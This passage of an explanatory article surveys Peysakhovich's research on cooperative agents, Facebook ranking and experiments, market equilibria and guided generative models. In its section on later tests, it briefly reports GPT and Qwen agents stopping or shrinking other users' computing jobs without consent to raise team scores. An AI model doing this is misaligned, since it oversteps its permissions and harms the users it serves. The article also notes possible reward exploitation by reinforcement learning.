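If the snack is for tomorrow, both systems discount it, but system 1 discounts it more. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the dieter chooses kale for tomorrow if the cost is below 3.3. Someone with a cost of 3 therefore eats a donut today and sincerely plans to eat kale tomorrow.

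Peysakhovich simulated such dieters on a grid containing both snacks. They walked around the donut to avoid temptation, but ate it if they started close by. The standard method inferred that they liked donuts, so an assistant relying on it might offer them one. A model with two systems correctly inferred that only system 1 liked them. But a version built on the false assumption that system 1 doesn't anticipate system 2's later choices got the dieters' preferences wrong, while a version with the opposite error still ranked them correctly. Peysakhovich also gave the models the true discount rates. The approach assumes that system 2 represents what a person really wants, which is debatable for someone who enjoys donuts.

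### Later tests and language models

Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation as maximizing the players' total reward. They acknowledge that people also care about equality and social norms, and that a different goal may suit less symmetric games. But two amTFT agents with different goals could each mistake the other's idea of fairness for cheating. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) proposes a version of amTFT that accepts several definitions of a good outcome and, before punishing, checks whether the agents disagree about which one to pursue.

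A group can also earn a high total reward but divide it very unequally. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play social dilemmas in groups of five. Populations of equally altruistic agents earned high totals, but a few agents received most of the reward. In a game about keeping a river clean, agents with varied and mostly altruistic preferences earned a total of 1,939 points, while the equally altruistic agents earned 564. In a game about harvesting apples, the equally altruistic agents did better.

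Another limitation is that amTFT's training uses the partner's rewards, which a real agent may not know. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies Axelrod's question for agents that learn only from their own rewards and lists amTFT among the closest earlier methods.

Many language models already cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without special training. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), three older models were at least as cooperative as a typical person over 100 rounds, although Llama 3 exploited any opponent who did not always cooperate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 cooperated almost 100% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round but only 25% when it saw 80.

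Axelrod wanted more than constant cooperation, and the pure cooperators' 56-point loss in Coins shows why. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for language models in social dilemmas, cites evidence that earlier models were especially forgiving and did not retaliate. Such models may need something like amTFT's punishments more than its cooperative training.

In more realistic work, though, cheating may not be the main problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with one coordinator working for everyone. amTFT's cooperative policy is also trained this way, as if a single agent controlled both players.

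With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value and a coordinator achieved 64%, partly because many agents did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In group orders and bookings, agents almost always sent the key request to the agent that would place the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message.

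Practical changes helped with both failures, which the threat of punishment would do little to prevent. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 cases succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

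Paliskara and colleagues also found that GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent, and that the teams usually scored higher when this happened. An agent that maximizes total reward might therefore do things that its users would object to.

Agents built on the same model can also fail by making the same choice when they need to choose differently, which is the reverse of the lever problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of nine agents wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number. In a road simulation in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents crowded onto one road after a warning that others might follow the same routing tip. In groups of 15 agents and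 five people, trips averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 minutes for the people.

### His stated views on AI

Peysakhovich's public remarks about AI are mostly optimistic and practical. In *Towards cooperative AI*, a 2017 talk at a machine learning conference, he described social dilemmas as ubiquitous in real life and presented the methods above as a way for agents to handle them. He and Lerer also argued that agents will need to suit human moral and social intuitions to work with people. They noted that people often judge others by results even when intentions would be a better guide, so an agent that is optimal in theory may still be a poor partner.

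In the Pacific Standard profile, he said that good decisions depend on "building more-accurate representations of the world" and called AI "a huge open frontier to explore."

Peysakhovich takes no position on catastrophic risks from AI or on how governments should regulate it in the profile or in his papers on cooperation. The profile and papers date from 2017 to 2020 and are about other subjects, so they reveal little about his views on either.

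## Causal inference, markets and generative models

Alongside his papers on cooperative agents, Peysakhovich worked on problems from Facebook's business, such as ranking posts and dividing advertising space. His more recent work is on models that generate text, images and molecules.

### Clickbait and what clicks miss

His best-documented product work is the News Feed change of August 2016. Peysakhovich and Hendrix counted a headline as clickbait if it withheld information readers needed to understand what the article was about, or if it exaggerated the article misleadingly. Their example of exaggeration is "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", the headline of an article about eating too many apples.

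A team at Facebook applied these criteria to thousands of headlines and checked one another's work. The company then built software that looked for phrases common in clickbait but not in other headlines, much as a spam filter does. Pages and websites that kept posting clickbait had their links ranked lower in the News Feed until they stopped. An earlier change had demoted posts that people clicked on and quickly left, but had not solved the problem. The announcement gives no figures for the software's accuracy or for how much clickbait it removed.

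Peysakhovich's homepage also mentions work on network effects and on better ways to measure hard-to-quantify outcomes. Measurement is the subject of "How Not to Drown in Numbers," a New York Times essay he wrote with Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, a data scientist at Google. They argue, according to Renee Ho's summary for Feedback Labs, that the things we can measure are never exactly the things we care about. Raising a number that is easy to measure therefore doesn't ensure a good decision, and analysts should ask what they have missed.

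Their remedy is to add surveys and human judgment. Facebook counts likes, clicks and comments, but it also asks people whether they want to see a particular post, and why. A system that only maximized clicks would promote clickbait, for example, even though users had told Facebook they wanted less of it. The essay cites a Gates Foundation study of teaching, in which the best predictions of student outcomes came from combining test gains with classroom observation and student surveys.

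### Learning from hundreds of experiments

Surveys can show what people want, but a company also needs to know what effect a change will have. *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (Peysakhovich and Eckles, 2017) gives the example of a site that wants to know how different types of video affect its users' behavior. People who watch many funny videos may have more free time, so a correlation could mislead. A single experiment may not isolate the effect of funny videos either, because recommending more of them also changes how many serious ones people watch.

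A site that has run hundreds of experiments for other purposes can combine them. Suppose one experiment adds 10 minutes of funny videos and removes 5 minutes of serious ones, and visits rise by 4. Another adds 5 funny minutes and 10 serious ones, and visits rise by 4.5. The only effects that fit both results are 0.5 visits for each funny minute and 0.2 for each serious one. With hundreds of experiments, a regression on the group averages estimates these effects.

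Economists call this method instrumental variables. It requires a source of random variation, here the assignment to test groups, that affects the outcome only through the variables being studied.

The difficulty is that chance never balances groups perfectly. One group will have slightly more people with free time, which raises both its viewing and its visits. This hardly matters if the experiment has a large effect, but most tests at an internet company are small adjustments. More experiments of the same size don't remove the problem, because each brings its own imbalance. With one causal variable, the formula for the remaining bias comes to:

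bias = bias of the plain correlation × N / (N + S)

N is the variance in the group averages that comes from chance, and S is the variance that comes from the experiments. If the two are equal, half the original bias remains no matter how many experiments the company runs. If S is nine times N, a tenth remains.

Peysakhovich and Eckles therefore ignore weak experiments by setting a group's difference from normal to zero if chance could easily explain it. This is a form of regularization, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting noise. Regularization usually adds some bias to make an estimate steadier, but here it reduces the bias and makes the estimate less steady, because fewer experiments contribute to it.

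They choose the cutoff by splitting each test group in half. They estimate the effects from the first half, then apply those estimates to that half's viewing figures to predict the second half's outcomes. Both halves had the same treatment but contain different people, so an estimate distorted by chance imbalances in the first half will predict badly.

They tested the method with data from 798 Facebook test groups and seven performance indicators. Nobody knows the true effects in such data, so they chose the effects themselves and simulated the outcomes. The standard instrumental variables method cut the error by more than 70% compared with plain correlations. The regularized version did better and came close to an ideal method that used the exact changes each experiment had caused in the indicators.

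However, the simulated outcomes satisfied the method's main assumption. On a real site, an experiment might also make pages load faster, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the effect of faster loading to the videos. Regularization also helped much less in artificial data where an experiment's effects on different indicators were unrelated.

### A market with two buyers

Predicting the effect of a change is harder in a market, where one buyer's decision alters the prices others pay. Peysakhovich's papers with Christian Kroer mostly concern Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a limited supply of items. A market equilibrium is a set of prices and a division of the items in which every buyer gets the best bundle they can afford and every item with a positive price sells out.

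Suppose Ann and Ben each have $10 to spend on a cake and a pie, which they can divide. Leftover money is worth nothing to them.

| | Whole cake | Whole pie |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to Ann** | 8 | 2 |
| **Value to Ben** | 6 | 2 |

Ann and Ben will spend all their money, so the two prices must add up to $20. Cake is worth four times as much as pie to Ann but only three times as much to Ben, so suppose Ann buys only cake and Ben buys some of both. Ben will buy both only if a dollar spent on either gives him the same value, so the cake must cost three times as much as the pie. The cake therefore costs $15 and the pie $5.

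Ann spends her $10 on two-thirds of the cake. Ben buys the other third for $5 and the whole pie for $5. Everything sells, and neither can do better at these prices, so this is an equilibrium. Ann's share is worth about 5.3 to her and Ben's is worth 4 to him. An equal split of both desserts would have given them 5 and 4. Neither prefers the other's share.

When budgets are equal, the equilibrium is also the division that maximizes the product of the buyers' values, so a computer can find it by solving an optimization problem. In the Meta Research interview, Kroer describes dividing course places fairly by giving students equal budgets of fake money.

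### Markets too large to solve

The calculation requires every buyer's value for every item, and it becomes unwieldy with thousands or millions of buyers. Kroer, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2019), in *Computing large market equilibria using abstractions*, found that standard software ran into numerical problems at around 130 buyers and 130 items. They developed a faster algorithm, and also borrowed an idea from poker programs, which solve a simplified game and apply the answer to the full one:

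1. Estimate any missing values from the known ones, as a film recommendation system does.
2. Group buyers with similar values, and replace each group with one representative buyer who has the group's combined budget. Do the same for items if necessary.
3. Find the equilibrium of this smaller market.
4. Divide each representative's items among the real buyers, either in proportion to their budgets or by solving another small market within the group.

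Kroer and colleagues proved that, with a proportional division, the amount a buyer could gain by shopping again at the same prices is no more than the total error in the values the simplified market uses for that buyer. The same limit applies to how much a buyer can envy another with an equal budget. Solving a market within each group reduces the possible gain from shopping again but can increase envy.

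One test treated 7,200 people's ratings of 100 jokes as the values they placed on them. With 720 representative buyers, the division achieved almost 90% of the full market's total value. People got about 85% of what they could have obtained by choosing freely at the computed prices. Simplification reduced value more in a market of 50 household items, which the researchers had chosen to be unlike one another.

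A market of 1,500 people and 1,500 films also kept most of its value when the team reduced each side to 150. This was an easier test because most of the ratings were missing, and the team had filled them in using a model based on the assumption that tastes follow simple patterns. In all these markets, the team also assumed that an item's value doesn't depend on what else a buyer gets, which isn't true of goods used together, such as a printer and its ink.

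### Pricing items as they arrive

An advertising system can't wait to see all the day's page views before it sells the first one. Gao, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2021), in *Online Market Equilibrium with Application to Fair Division*, proposed a method called PACE for items that arrive one at a time. Each buyer bids the item's value times a personal multiplier, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Each buyer's multiplier then changes, within fixed limits:

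new multiplier = budget per item / average value received per item so far

Suppose a buyer has a budget of 50 cents per item and has received an average value of 0.8 over nine items. The multiplier is 0.625, so the buyer bids $1.25 for an item worth 2. If the bid loses, the average falls to 0.72 and the buyer would bid about $1.39 for the next such item. If it wins, the average rises to 0.92 and the next bid would be about $1.09. Buyers who have received less value therefore bid more, and nobody needs to know which items will arrive later.

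If the items are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the buyers' average values and spending under PACE approach those of the ordinary equilibrium. In experiments with up to 2,876 buyers, most quantities were on average within 5% of their equilibrium levels after ten items per buyer. Spending took much longer to settle, and the budgets are long-run targets rather than strict caps. PACE is therefore better suited to distributing donations among food banks with fake money than to spending an advertiser's real budget.

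### Taxes and subsidies for parity

A market equilibrium can treat groups unequally. An advertiser may want to show a job ad to men and women alike, but if other advertisers pay more to reach young women, the job ad will mostly reach men. In *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022), Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier showed how a platform can correct such results through prices. The paper was published at a conference in 2023.

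The platform adds the rule it wants, such as equal exposure for groups A and B, to the optimization problem that finds the equilibrium. The solution shows how strongly the rule constrains each purchase, which determines the tax or subsidy on that purchase. For equal exposure, an advertiser pays a tax on views from the group it already reaches more and receives an equal subsidy on views from the other.

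A platform that doesn't know the advertisers' values can find the right rates by trial and error:

new tax on group A = old tax + step size × (views from A − views from B)

The subsidy on group B changes by the same amount. If the same market repeats and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the taxes converge to ones that enforce the rule. Simulations with eight buyers and ten items came close within 50 rounds.

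But parity can backfire, as in an example where a job advertiser values a view from group A at $0.40 and one from group B at $1.50. Without the rule, it buys a third of the available B views at $1.50 each and no A views. With the rule, it has to buy equal amounts. One of each is worth $1.90 to it but costs $2, so it leaves the market and neither group sees the job. An ordinary advertiser benefits most, because it can now buy the B views more cheaply. If a second job advertiser had been reaching group A and left for the same reason, group A, which the rule was supposed to help, would see fewer job ads than before.

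A simpler rule, which sets a minimum exposure and pays for it with a subsidy, avoids some of this waste. But it can still hurt some of the subsidized buyers by pushing their competitors towards the items they want. These examples are constructed, and the paper argues for careful intervention rather than none. A platform that imposes parity should at least check whether the advertisers it regulates stay on the platform.

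### Language models and cell images

In *Attention Sorting*, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that language models often missed relevant documents early in a long input. They improved the models' answers by repeatedly reordering the documents so that those receiving the most attention came last. They tested models from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

MONET, from December 2025, is a model by Peysakhovich and colleagues that predicts a cell painting image from an ordinary microscope image. Cell painting uses fluorescent dyes to make the parts of a cell visible, but it is slow, and its chemicals fix the cells in place, so they can't be filmed as they change. MONET has 250 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on more than 8 million images. To make a video, it uses the first generated frame as a reference for the others, which reduces flicker.

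The team checked whether the generated images preserved useful information by training a classifier to recognize how a drug acts on cells. The classifier scored about 90% as high with generated images as with real stains. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so the 90% figure slightly overstates how well the generated images performed. For example, a classifier that scored 0.8 with real stains would score 0.72 with generated images, keeping about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

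The classifier did better with generated stains than with the original microscope images, and larger versions of MONET gave better results. But the model had trained mostly on a few cancer cell lines and needed further training to work well on images of human fibroblasts (connective tissue cells) from a different microscope. Its developers present it as a complement to real staining.

### Changing a model's goal without retraining

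Companies often use reinforcement learning to make a language model's answers more helpful or less harmful. If they later want a different balance, they have to retrain the model. Peysakhovich and Berman proposed reward-weighted classifier-free guidance (RCFG), which applies a new reward as the model generates text.

It requires a model that can write with or without a list of desired properties. For molecules, the properties might be weight and solubility. The user supplies a reward function that scores any list of properties, and the method then works as follows:

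1. Take a sample of property lists from real molecules and calculate the reward for each. Subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, so that good lists have positive rewards and bad ones negative.
2. Before each token, run the model once without any properties and once with each list.
3. Give each possible next token a new score, and pick the token at random with probabilities based on the scores:

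score = log π(token) + γ × average of { r(y) × [log π(token | y) − log π(token)] }

Here π(token) is the token's usual probability given the text so far, π(token | y) is its probability when the model is also conditioned on property list y, r(y) is the standardized reward, and γ sets the strength of the guidance.

Suppose there are two lists, with rewards of 1 and −1. A token usually has a probability of 0.2, but this rises to 0.4 with the good list and falls to 0.1 with the bad one. Both changes raise the token's weight. When γ is 2, the formula multiplies that weight by four, from 0.2 to 0.8, then rescales all the tokens' weights to add up to 1.

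The justification comes from the token's Q value, its expected final reward. By Bayes' rule, this equals:

Q(token) = sum over y of r(y) × P(y | text so far) × π(token | y) / π(token)

The last fraction shows how much the token raises the chance of ending up with properties y. A model that can generate text with requested properties therefore already contains the information needed to calculate Q values, so, as with amTFT, there is no need to train a separate network to predict them. Favoring tokens with high Q values is roughly one step of policy improvement.

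RCFG only approximates this. It averages logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of an average, which undervalues tokens whose results vary widely. It also uses the overall frequency of each property list, although some lists become impossible once part of the molecule has been generated. Finally, the mathematical argument for using logarithms assumes that no reward is negative, but standardization makes some rewards negative. The argument therefore makes the method plausible, but experiments have to show that it works.

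Peysakhovich and Berman trained a small language model to write molecules with up to 25 specified properties. More than 99% of its molecules were chemically valid. They then chose 24 reward functions from 50 that Claude Opus had suggested. One function favors molecules with a molecular weight near 400, a polar surface area near 90, and as few hydrogen bond donors as possible.

In the table, 0 is the unguided model's average reward and 1 is the reward for the properties that the researchers judged best.

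| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| RCFG with 2 property lists | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| RCFG with 8 lists | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| RCFG with 64 lists | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Asking directly for the best properties | 0.73 | 0.78 |

With 64 lists, RCFG roughly matched 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning without making the molecules less varied. After 2,000 steps, reinforcement learning did better on 16 of the 24 functions and RCFG on seven, with one tie. Part of reinforcement learning's high mean comes from a few functions where it found molecules quite unlike the training data. The researchers weren't sure whether to count this as success or exploiting a flaw in the reward.

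Asking directly for the best properties usually worked better than RCFG. But users may know which tradeoffs they would accept without knowing the best achievable combination, and some combinations are rare or impossible. When the goal was a drug-like molecule with low fat solubility, asking directly scored −0.14, worse than no guidance, while RCFG scored 0.59.

RCFG also takes a lot of computation to run. With 64 lists, the model makes 65 predictions for every token, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning makes one. RCFG therefore makes most sense when goals change often. Training the model to imitate RCFG for 50 steps before reinforcement learning made the later learning much faster, but longer imitation eventually failed, and repeating it between rounds of reinforcement learning was unstable.

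The paper opens with the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it tests RCFG only on molecules. Peysakhovich and Berman explain that standard datasets of language preferences contain few real conflicts, because qualities such as helpfulness and humor are mostly independent and harmful answers are rare. Chatbots would also be harder because people or other models have to judge whether an answer is harmful, while software can calculate a molecule's weight exactly. RCFG would inherit any mistakes in those judgments.
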